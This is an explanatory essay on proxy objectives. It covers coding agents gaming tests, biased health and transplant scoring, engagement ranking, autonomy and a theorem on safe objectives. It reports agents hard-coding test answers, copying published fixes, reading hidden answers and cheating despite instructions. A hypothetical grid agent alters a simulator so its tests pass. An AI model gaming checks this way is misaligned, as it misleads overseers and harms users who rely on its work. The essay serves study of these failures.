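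The SpecBench paper also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, using a different set of tests. Nobody had optimised the compiler for SpecBench, but it still had a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs, so they never exposed this fault.

A gap of zero can also mislead, since a program that fails both sets of tests has no gap. The measure therefore works best as an estimate of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality. It may matter little to a user whether a program fails because of cheating or a mistake. The distinction matters more to a developer, since a more skilled model may fix the mistake but could also cheat more effectively.

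Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, reviewed solutions individually to check what held-out tests detect. They gave three coding agents 145 programming problems with sound tests. Nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Of these, four were honest attempts, two were reward hacks, and three used shortcuts that did not solve the problem in general. Three other shortcuts passed both the visible and held-out tests. Although the numbers are small, they show that held-out tests can fail honest attempts and miss shortcuts.

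Records of what an agent did can provide better evidence of gaming. Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used language models to examine 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent knowingly chose a specific way of bypassing the task, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. One agent wrote seven working tests but put them in the wrong file. It did not deserve to pass, but nothing suggested that it was cheating. To check the method, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models matched their verdict on all 31.

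An agent can also game a test after being told not to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the research institute MIRI, describes a 2025 experiment by the evaluator METR. The model hacked the task in 80 per cent of attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80 per cent when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95 per cent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. Misunderstood instructions are therefore unlikely to explain most of these hacks.

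### Whether more capable systems game more

Pan and colleagues found that more capable models often achieved lower true utility. They varied their models' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. In some experiments they also trained the models for longer, or gave them finer control or better information. In four of the five harmful cases, true utility fell sharply once models passed a certain size, and there was little sign of this in the results from smaller models.

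One of the five cases depends on a debatable choice of true objective. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Pan and colleagues used patients' health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true objective. Larger models reduced the risk but gave more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the simulation the other way round, with health as the true objective and a proxy that puts the cost of insulin first. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the treatment that Pan and colleagues counted as a failure.

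By contrast, SpecBench found smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores for models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But almost all the models had visible scores near 100 per cent, so the gap was roughly 100 minus the held-out score. The finding therefore shows little more than that stronger models wrote better programs.

The experiments also differ in whether an agent can earn the top score honestly. In SpecBench, a more skilled agent can do so because a correct program can get full marks on both sets of tests. In the harmful cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the proxy rewarded behaviour that conflicted with the true objective. In the ramp simulation, for example, models that were better at raising the average speed made traffic worse. Pan and colleagues also trained each model on the faulty proxy, whereas Zhao and colleagues used models that were already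 trained, so the visible tests could guide and filter the models' programs but could not change the models.

If this explanation is right, more capable models should cheat more often when no honest solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested this with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any model that passes must have cheated. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 54 per cent of one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so capability was not the only influence.

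Gabor and colleagues found that Codex wrote answers to specific tests into its program in four of nine problems with faulty tests, such as tests that rejected some correct answers, compared with one of 145 problems with sound tests. Across a wider group of models, they found no significant trend in gaming over time, though rates fell among newer Anthropic reasoning models. They warn that gaming may have moved to harder tasks than those in their benchmark.

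### Models released in 2026

Capable models also take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Several coding benchmarks use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so an agent may find the published fix online or in the project's version history. Jain's 2026 article for the coding-tool company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its score dropped sharply when Cursor blocked the version history and restricted internet access.

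Luo and colleagues compared several generations of models on the same benchmark. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

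Violations rose steeply and then fell in the newest models from both companies. Part of the fall occurs because a model that stops copying a fix may fail the task, which then drops out of the comparison. But this explains little of the change at Anthropic. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67 per cent.

The newer models may also have had fewer opportunities to commit violations. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet and to version histories, and most of the fall was in violations that used those histories, so they do not attribute the fall to better alignment. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, however, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the rate rose from 1.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 3 per cent for Fable 5.1, while it fell from 13 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

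Blocking one way to cheat can leave another open. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked the command that an agent had used to read a hidden answer, but another readable copy remained on the system, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. In a different task, three models had passed by downloading a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. After the researchers blocked internet access and gave each model three new attempts, only Fable 5 passed, and only once, which showed that the original scores had greatly overstated what the models could do.

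*Open-Endedness Bench* (October 2026) also found that gaming depended heavily on the task. Most runs on one test of software tool use showed signs of reward hacking, but no agent hacked a mathematics test. Models also differed in how often they hacked and in the methods they used. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 hacks per run and Kimi K3 averaged 0.8, nearly always by checking which test questions had gone wrong and writing training examples to cover them. Two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. In three of their four hacks, they repeated the same procedure with different random starting points and reported the best result, which takes advantage of the optimiser's curse.

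## Wrong objectives in automated decisions about people

When an optimiser ranks patients, defendants or social media posts, a wrong objective can harm people who had no part in choosing it, whereas a coding agent that games its tests usually harms mainly the people who rely on its code. Who is harmed depends partly on four choices: the outcome the system predicts, how far ahead it counts outcomes, which behaviour it treats as evidence of what people value, and whether it allows for its own effects on people and data.

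### Medical costs as a proxy for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who most need the extra care. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one used across the country. Its inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. Its target, the quantity it learned to predict, was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

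The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' health and costs in the year the scores covered.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

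The forecasts could be accurate about cost and still misleading about illness because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending in one group and $1,500 in another. Patients with predicted costs of $6,000 then have three conditions in the first group and four in the second, and more accurate cost forecasts would not change that. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the lower spending reflects other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, as well as lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

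The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
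| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending.

The researchers also simulated a correction to the original algorithm's selections, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which would not be available in advance, so 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

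The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The original target had some justification. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The number of chronic conditions is also only a proxy, since it measures how ill patients are, while the hospital wants to know how much the programme would help them. It also misses undiagnosed conditions, so if Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

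### Five years of survival after a liver transplant

An objective can be based on predictions of the right kind of outcome but cover too short a period. In 2018 the UK's transplant service began to offer many donor livers nationally to named adult patients. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the service expected the change to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, an estimate of how much longer each patient would live with the liver than without it, based on information about the donor and the patient.

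The score counts only five years of survival. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, explains that the service lacked longer-term data when it designed the scheme. The organisations argue that the limit makes the score underestimate the benefit to younger people.

In a simplified example, a 30-year-old would live for two years without a liver transplant and 40 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live for one year without and 12 years with. A transplant would give the younger patient 38 extra years and the older patient 11. If only the first five years count, the gains are 5 − 2 = 3 years and 5 − 1 = 4 years, so the older patient gets the liver. Both patients would survive the full five years after a transplant, so the ranking depends entirely on who would die sooner without one.

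The limit alone would not put an older patient ahead of a younger one with the same outlook without a transplant, but the score also uses age to predict survival. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) found that the predicted benefit of a transplant rose with age. UKELD measures the severity of liver disease, and patients usually need a score of at least 49 to join the waiting list. Some older patients below that minimum had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with scores above 60. If older patients do die sooner without a transplant, the forecasts could be accurate and the ranking still wrong by a standard that counts whole lifetimes.

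Attia and colleagues also report that the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients, but that death rates became equal across ages and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. The health service defends the scheme with similar results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues evaluated its first two years in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), and found fewer deaths on the waiting list and no harm to survival after transplants. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives, and said that the service investigates signs that the scheme may disadvantage some patients.

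The evaluation shows that the scheme achieved much of what its designers intended, but it does not address the patient organisations' objection to what the designers left out, including quality of life during the wait. One patient waited more than three years, had become too ill to work by the second year, and described the experience as existing, not living.

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score several times. It updated the underlying estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped giving weight to whether a patient was already in hospital. It also adjusted the score after finding an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. A larger review followed in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement on the draft, supports its recommendations that the new score should not use age as an unadjusted variable and should include quality of life, and that patients should be able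 to appeal. The charity also complains that the service had left some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years.

Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the age study with Attia, would help lead its implementation.

Counting more years would help younger patients, but forecasts become less certain as they reach further ahead, and a longer horizon can change how people behave. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes LYFT, a proposed score for allocating kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant. People would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed at a younger age, which would have weakened their incentive to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal failed.

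### Engagement as a proxy for what users want

Social media companies rank posts partly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares. This treats engagement as evidence that people value a post, but people also reply to posts that make them angry.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected about ten posts from the top of each user's algorithmic feed and about ten from a feed that showed the newest posts first. The users then answered questions about the posts, including whether they wanted to see similar posts. Because each person rated both sets, differences between users could not explain the results.

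Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the chronological ones. They did slightly prefer the algorithm's choices across all posts. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable proxy for users' preferences overall, but a poor one for their preferences about political posts.

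The researchers also ranked the collected posts by each user's stated preferences. The resulting feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they could favour posts that agreed with the user's existing views. A platform that wants users to see opposing opinions would still be optimising a proxy that omits this goal.

The experiment does not show how such a feed would perform in regular use. Each new ranking drew on only about 20 posts, and the experiment did not test whether people who used the feed for weeks would be more satisfied or spend less time on the platform. A company would also be able to ask users about only a small fraction of posts, so it would have to predict most of the answers, and some predictions would be wrong.

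### Feedback on people and data

A decision can change the outcome that the system predicts, or the records that engineers later use to judge the system. In the examples so far, people and data stay fixed while the system measures them.

Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and residents report 20 in each. A police patrol finds another 30 a month in whichever district it patrols. In the month before a new program starts, the records happen to show 21 offences in the north and 20 in the south. The program sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, which is the north. The next month's records show 50 offences there and 20 in the south, so the patrol returns to the north. After a year, the recorded totals are 621 in the north and 260 in the south, even though both districts had the same amount of crime. The program has also correctly predicted every month which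 district would record more crime, so testing it against those records would reveal no error.

*Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) connects this kind of loop with PredPol, a commercial program that recommended where police should go. Critics accused it of amplifying past biases, and later modelling studies showed how repeated decisions could do so. Each recommendation might look reasonable as a single forecast, but the harm came from treating successive decisions as independent when each one affected the data for the next.

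Earlier decisions can also distort the data before anyone builds a model. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to return to hospital. These patients had often gone to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. A hospital that used the forecast to give them less care would take away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

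Predictions can also affect people more directly. A lender that charges a higher rate to someone it considers risky makes the loan harder to repay, and a higher bail amount can increase the chance of reoffending. People also adapt to the measures used to judge them. Job applicants fill their résumés with words from the advertisement, and borrowers open retail credit cards to improve their credit scores. Those who know how to do this gain an advantage, whether or not they are better workers or more likely to repay.

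A recommender system can also change what its users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A system that optimises for long-term engagement can increase it by moving users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. For example, if a service has far more videos about one topic than any other, it may get more engagement by making that topic someone's main interest than by serving the interests they already have.

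The researchers trained a model to predict how users' preferences would respond to different recommenders, including undeployed ones. They treated some preference changes as safe, such as those that would happen without the system's interference, and penalised recommenders for causing changes outside that range. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. The experiments show that the incentive to manipulate preferences exists and that an optimiser can act on it, but not how strongly commercial systems do so. The remedy also requires someone to decide which preference changes are acceptable.

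### Value choices in the formula

Laufer and colleagues argue that value choices enter every part of an optimisation problem: the objective, the constraints, and the decisions that the optimiser may change. This would include choices that can look technical, such as how many years to count. Their example is a city that wants good public transport but has limited money. If it hires private companies, they may maximise profit while meeting a minimum level of service in poorer areas. A public agency could instead maximise access within a budget. Both approaches include access and cost, but they can lead to very different bus routes.

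The difference arises because a constraint has no influence once a plan satisfies it. If a company must run at least four buses a day to a poor district and a fifth would lose money, it will run four. An agency that maximises access has a reason to run the fifth if it can afford it. Similarly, a property developer who must include some low-rent flats will tend to include the minimum.

The options given to the optimiser can matter even more. The hospital's algorithm decides who gets a place in the programme, but not how many places there should be. Similarly, a court that uses predictions of who will fail to appear may consider only whom to detain. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues point out that it could instead help defendants get to court. However accurate its forecasts, an optimiser cannot choose to provide that help unless its designers have made it an option.

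A reader can't tell from a formula why its designer left a value out. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles and ends up with a factory with dangerous conditions. The designer may not have known about the conditions, or may have omitted them deliberately so that the calculation would justify the choice. The formula is the same in both cases, so establishing responsibility requires other evidence.

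For this reason, they object to justifying a decision by calling it "optimal". With a suitable objective and a narrow enough set of options, any decision is optimal. The people affected therefore learn very little from the word unless they also know what the system optimised and which alternatives it considered.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object more broadly to systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then make decisions about them. They call this predictive optimisation. The term includes a model that selects students by predicted grades, but not a fixed admissions rule or a model that imitates past admissions officers. PredPol is not included because it made decisions about places rather than people.

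The researchers identified 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight for detailed study. The eight cover criminal defendants, job applicants, students, borrowers, child maltreatment, suicide risk, medical risk and life insurance. The researchers raise seven objections to such systems, three of which concern faulty targets, unrepresentative data and people who adapt their behaviour.

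Another objection is that an accurate prediction may not show what to do. A student who plans to move to another city may be very likely to drop out, but extra tutoring would not change that. The same tutoring might keep a struggling student enrolled, even one with a lower predicted risk. To decide whom to tutor, the college needs to know how much difference tutoring would make to each student, and past records of who dropped out do not directly show this.

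Predictions about people are also often inaccurate. Epic, a US health technology company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Researchers also found that a simple formula with two inputs predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, a tool that uses 137.

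Even good predictions can produce more errors for one group than for another. Suppose a court uses a tool that rates each defendant's chance of reoffending as either 60 or 20 per cent, and detains everyone rated at 60 per cent. Suppose also that these figures are correct for each of two groups of 100 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all detained | 50 | 20 |
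| People with a 20% risk, all released | 50 | 80 |
| People who would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, people detained | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

A score means the same thing in both groups, yet people in group A who would not reoffend are three times as likely to be detained. Equalising these detention rates would require scores that mean different things in each group or a different threshold for each. This conflict is provably unavoidable when the groups reoffend at different rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. Designers therefore have to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

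The remaining objection is that people need a practical way to challenge mistakes. Providing one requires explanations, access to data, and staff to review appeals, all of which reduce the savings from automation. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues found no satisfactory appeals process in any of the eight cases. They conclude that people should presume predictive optimisation illegitimate until its developers show otherwise, and provide 27 questions for developers to answer. They accept that less justification is needed when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

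They also suggest alternatives. A college could set a minimum standard and draw lots among the applicants who meet it, which would avoid claiming to predict differences that nobody can predict. Public bodies could return to simple published categories, or combine them with statistics.

The evidence for the general claim is uneven. The researchers chose well-documented, high-stakes systems, which may have more known problems than others. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case, but for Velogica, the life insurance system, the evidence for all seven was only partial or circumstantial. Showing that a system has a fault doesn't establish that the alternative is better. The researchers argue that technical changes cannot remove the seven faults, but a new target removed most of the measured racial gap in the health programme. They would reply that the new target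 is still a proxy, which is true, but a much smaller error may be acceptable if every available method has some error.

### Poor proxies in human decisions

People who make decisions without an algorithm also rely on poor proxies. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment can be inconsistent, costly and biased, and may not follow any stated goal. Rules written by officials have similar problems. Governments often do not test whether the rules achieve their aims, and organised groups can win special treatment for their members.

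Doctors in the health programme saw additional information about patients and could have corrected the algorithm's errors, but they corrected only a small part of them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 per cent. The limits of human review partly explain why a better objective can help more than another reviewer.

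Human discretion worked better than the national score for some liver patients. The score does not cover livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, and transplant centres allocate these themselves. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often affects younger adults, because doctors could partly make up for these patients' low priority under the score. The charity wants centres to keep this freedom until the service has shown that the new score is fair.

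People can inspect a written objective, test it on past cases and change it for everyone at once. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap to the cost target because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. They describe such access as unusual because most large systems are proprietary. Finding a similar bias in the private judgments of thousands of doctors would be harder, and correcting it would mean changing how each of them decides.

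Even when an objective is written down, the people it affects may find it hard to examine. The patient organisations that responded to the liver review said the weights in the score were unclear and asked for independent experts to review the calculation.

Simple rules are easier to challenge because critics can point to the exact line that needs changing. Until December 2026, when a donor aged 16 or over died in the UK, children waiting for a heart came behind adults in the queue. This rule disadvantaged young patients without any machine learning. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times as long, and on 2 December the transplant service announced that it would give children much higher priority from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

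## How autonomy changes the cost of a specification error

Autonomy is how much a system does, and how far its actions reach, before a person reviews them. With more autonomy, the same error in the utility function has more time and room to do damage.

Suppose an insurer's program settles 10,000 small claims a day. Because of an error in its objective, it wrongly refuses 1 per cent of them, and each wrong refusal costs a customer £200. The daily harm is

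10,000 × 0.01 × £200 = £20,000.

If the insurer corrects the objective after two days, the error has cost £40,000. If it takes 60 days, the cost is £1.2 million.

### The parts of autonomy

The faster a program works, the more harm an error does before it is corrected. A program that settled 100,000 claims a day with the same error would do £400,000 of harm in two days. To limit the harm to £40,000, the insurer would have to correct the error in less than five hours.

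The number of unreviewed steps matters because later steps build on earlier mistakes. An agent might assess a claim, write to the customer, close the file and update the customer's risk rating before anyone looks at its work. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a harmful mistake, about 40 per cent of 50-step tasks will contain at least one. The tests developers rely on can also miss faults in long tasks. SpecBench found that the gap between results on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the program.

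Reach is the number of people and other systems that an action can affect. If the program adds refused customers to a fraud register that other insurers use, one wrong refusal can lead to several more. Reach also grows when many companies use the same program, because they all make the same error at once.

The harm that remains after someone finds the error depends on how much of it can be reversed. If the insurer can trace and repay nine out of ten customers, the lasting loss after 60 days falls from £1.2 million to £120,000, apart from any harm customers suffered while waiting. Deleted records and failed medical treatment are much harder to put right.

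Finally, a system may be able to affect its own score. Suppose the insurer scores the program partly on the number of open complaints and also lets it close them. The program can then improve its score by closing complaints unread, which also removes the evidence that would have revealed the wrong refusals. An error the insurer would have found in two days may last 60 days.

A system can have a lot of autonomy in one respect and little in another. AlphaEvolve can test thousands of programs without supervision, but a bad program does little harm if it stays in an isolated environment until a person examines it. A slower agent with access to a company's bank account could do far more damage in a single step.

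### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people could lose control of a machine simply because it works faster than they do. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps not until long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react.

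An off switch does not solve this problem, because people also need to know when to use it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to a patient whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no information about his body's position. In another example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. The factory fills with bottles the owner cannot sell, and he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

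Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene", its users had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want. One of his examples was a machine that learns to fight a "push-button war" from war games, because nobody could give it enough experience of a real one. If the games' rules for winning did not match a country's real interests, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

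Wiener's evidence that machines could surpass their designers came from checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, published a reply that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Apart from occasional malfunctions, he held, a machine puts out only what people have put in. The quotation appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* gives a fuller version that includes the words "Wiener to the contrary".

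Samuel did not change his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and said that computers had greatly benefited humanity. In another draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

The bottle factory is consistent with almost everything Samuel said. It has no will of its own and does exactly what its program requires, and the fault lies with the person who chose the objective. But even if Samuel is right about who is responsible for the unsaleable bottles, that is no reason to expect fewer of them. His account of how programs work is also out of date. The developers of a language model specify its data and training method, but they do not write the rules by which it derives one intention from another, and they run tests to find out how it behaves.

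Wiener's premise about speed still holds, and Samuel himself said computers were a million times faster than the brain. But speed alone does not explain the harm at the bottle factory, where the owner had six months to check the warehouse. The amount of harm depends on how fast it builds up compared with how often someone checks for it, and a company can change both.

Wiener also compared machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants a wish exactly as worded. The comparison only partly fits current language models, which can often tell what a user meant but do not always act on it.

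### A definition of catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues, whose model compares a capable agent with one that knows nothing, give the idea of a dangerous objective a mathematical form. Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the highest average true utility that an agent can achieve without any information about its environment or about what people want. They treat it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI.
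- The primordial value is the highest average true utility that results when an agent knows its environment perfectly but optimises a function that contains no information about what people want.

Under this definition, performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these baselines. If the threshold is as high as the definition allows, any result worse than the contemporary value counts as a catastrophe, even if nobody would ordinarily call it one.

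One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent acted at random, it would probably do little harm, because even writing a change that the company accepted would take considerable skill. A highly capable agent might have the objective of minimising the number of power cuts while its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts occur because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The agent could reduce the number of cuts by raising the limits at which this happens, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid would then appear more reliable while the risk of a massive blackout grew.

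Marklund and colleagues assume that random behaviour is relatively safe, and in their simplest example they state this as a condition on the probabilities. The assumption is reasonable for the coding agent because someone must accept each change before it takes effect. It would be less reasonable for a program that could open and close the grid's switches directly, since even random commands might cause a blackout.

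### How much information a safe objective needs

The designer in the model chooses an objective before the agent learns about its environment. The main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about true utility that this objective must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. Let T be the safety threshold, and let q be the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The minimum number of bits is

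(1/a) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))].

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities T and q, respectively. It grows as good outcomes become rarer, because the designer must give more information to pick one out.

The factor 1/a arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent would have to go through about a million safe outcomes, on average, before finding one it could bring about. The objective must therefore serve as a contingency plan covering a huge number of outcomes.

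Suppose T is 0.5, q is 0.001 and a is one in a million. The bracket is then

0.5 × log₂(500) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 3.98 bits,

and the minimum is about 4 million bits. That may sound like a lot, but it is half a megabyte, less than many digital photographs. The table shows how the minimum changes with q and a when T stays at 0.5.

| q | Highest attainability (a) | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
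| 0.001 | One in a thousand | 500 bytes |
| 0.001 | One in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.001 | One in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes |
| 0.001 | One in a million billion | 500 terabytes |

Making q a thousand times smaller only slightly more than doubles the minimum information the objective must contain, whereas making outcomes a thousand times less attainable multiplies that minimum by a thousand. An objective that meets the minimum could still be unsafe.

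Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying outcomes for a real system would take too much information to be practical. For the coding agent, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, including requests, data and test results. They suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of records.

This estimate conflates the size of a record with the information needed to pick out a safe one. A complete record may take terabytes to write out, but the bracket in the theorem depends on the second quantity. If one record in a thousand is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long the records are. It would take a terabyte only if about one record in 2 to the power of 8 trillion were safe. Safe outcomes could be that rare if most possible records look like random noise, just as almost no random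 arrangement of pixels looks like a photograph. The claim that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how seldom any given one is attainable, and the theorem supplies neither figure.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that true utility is independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. Human preferences don't fit this assumption, because someone who learns that a blackout in Leeds would be bad can infer that one in Bradford would be bad too.

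Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same true utility. One group's utility still gives no information about another's. The formula is the same except that a is now the attainability of the most attainable group.

They doubt that this would reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, so a group is no more attainable than a single outcome. At the opposite extreme, if a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. With T at 0.5 and q at 0.001, the minimum then falls from 4 million bits to about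 6 bits.

The coding agent probably lies between these extremes. An agent may be unable to produce one exact sequence of sensor readings but able to produce some sequence in which the lights stay on. If people can describe what they want as broad categories of outcomes that the agent can reach, they may need far less information than the original theorem suggests.

The theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. In practice the two are related, because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves. Power stations, hospitals and contracts make some good outcomes easier to reach and give a capable agent evidence about what people value.

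Another assumption is that the objective never changes. The researchers suggest that continued learning could make it less important to get the original objective right, for example if the agent asked its designer about outcomes it was unsure of. The assumption becomes more realistic as the agent gets more autonomy. If the insurer reviews its program every two days, it can revise the objective as it learns. If nobody reviews the program for 60 days, the objective stays fixed for that time, and a later revision can't undo anything irreversible the agent has done.

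The agent in the theorem also knows its environment completely and finds the best possible way to raise its score. No real system does this, and the theorem does not show how capable an agent must be before it causes harm. Marklund and colleagues add that developers often stop training a model before deploying it, so the deployed model is not explicitly optimising an objective based on outcomes. It might still behave as if it were, and they leave open when such a model would be safe.

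According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. The mathematics does cover many kinds of objectives, whether someone writes them in code or a model learns them from human ratings. But the conclusion that an objective will lead to catastrophe also depends on all the paper's other assumptions, several of which describe current systems poorly.

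### Gains from limited capability

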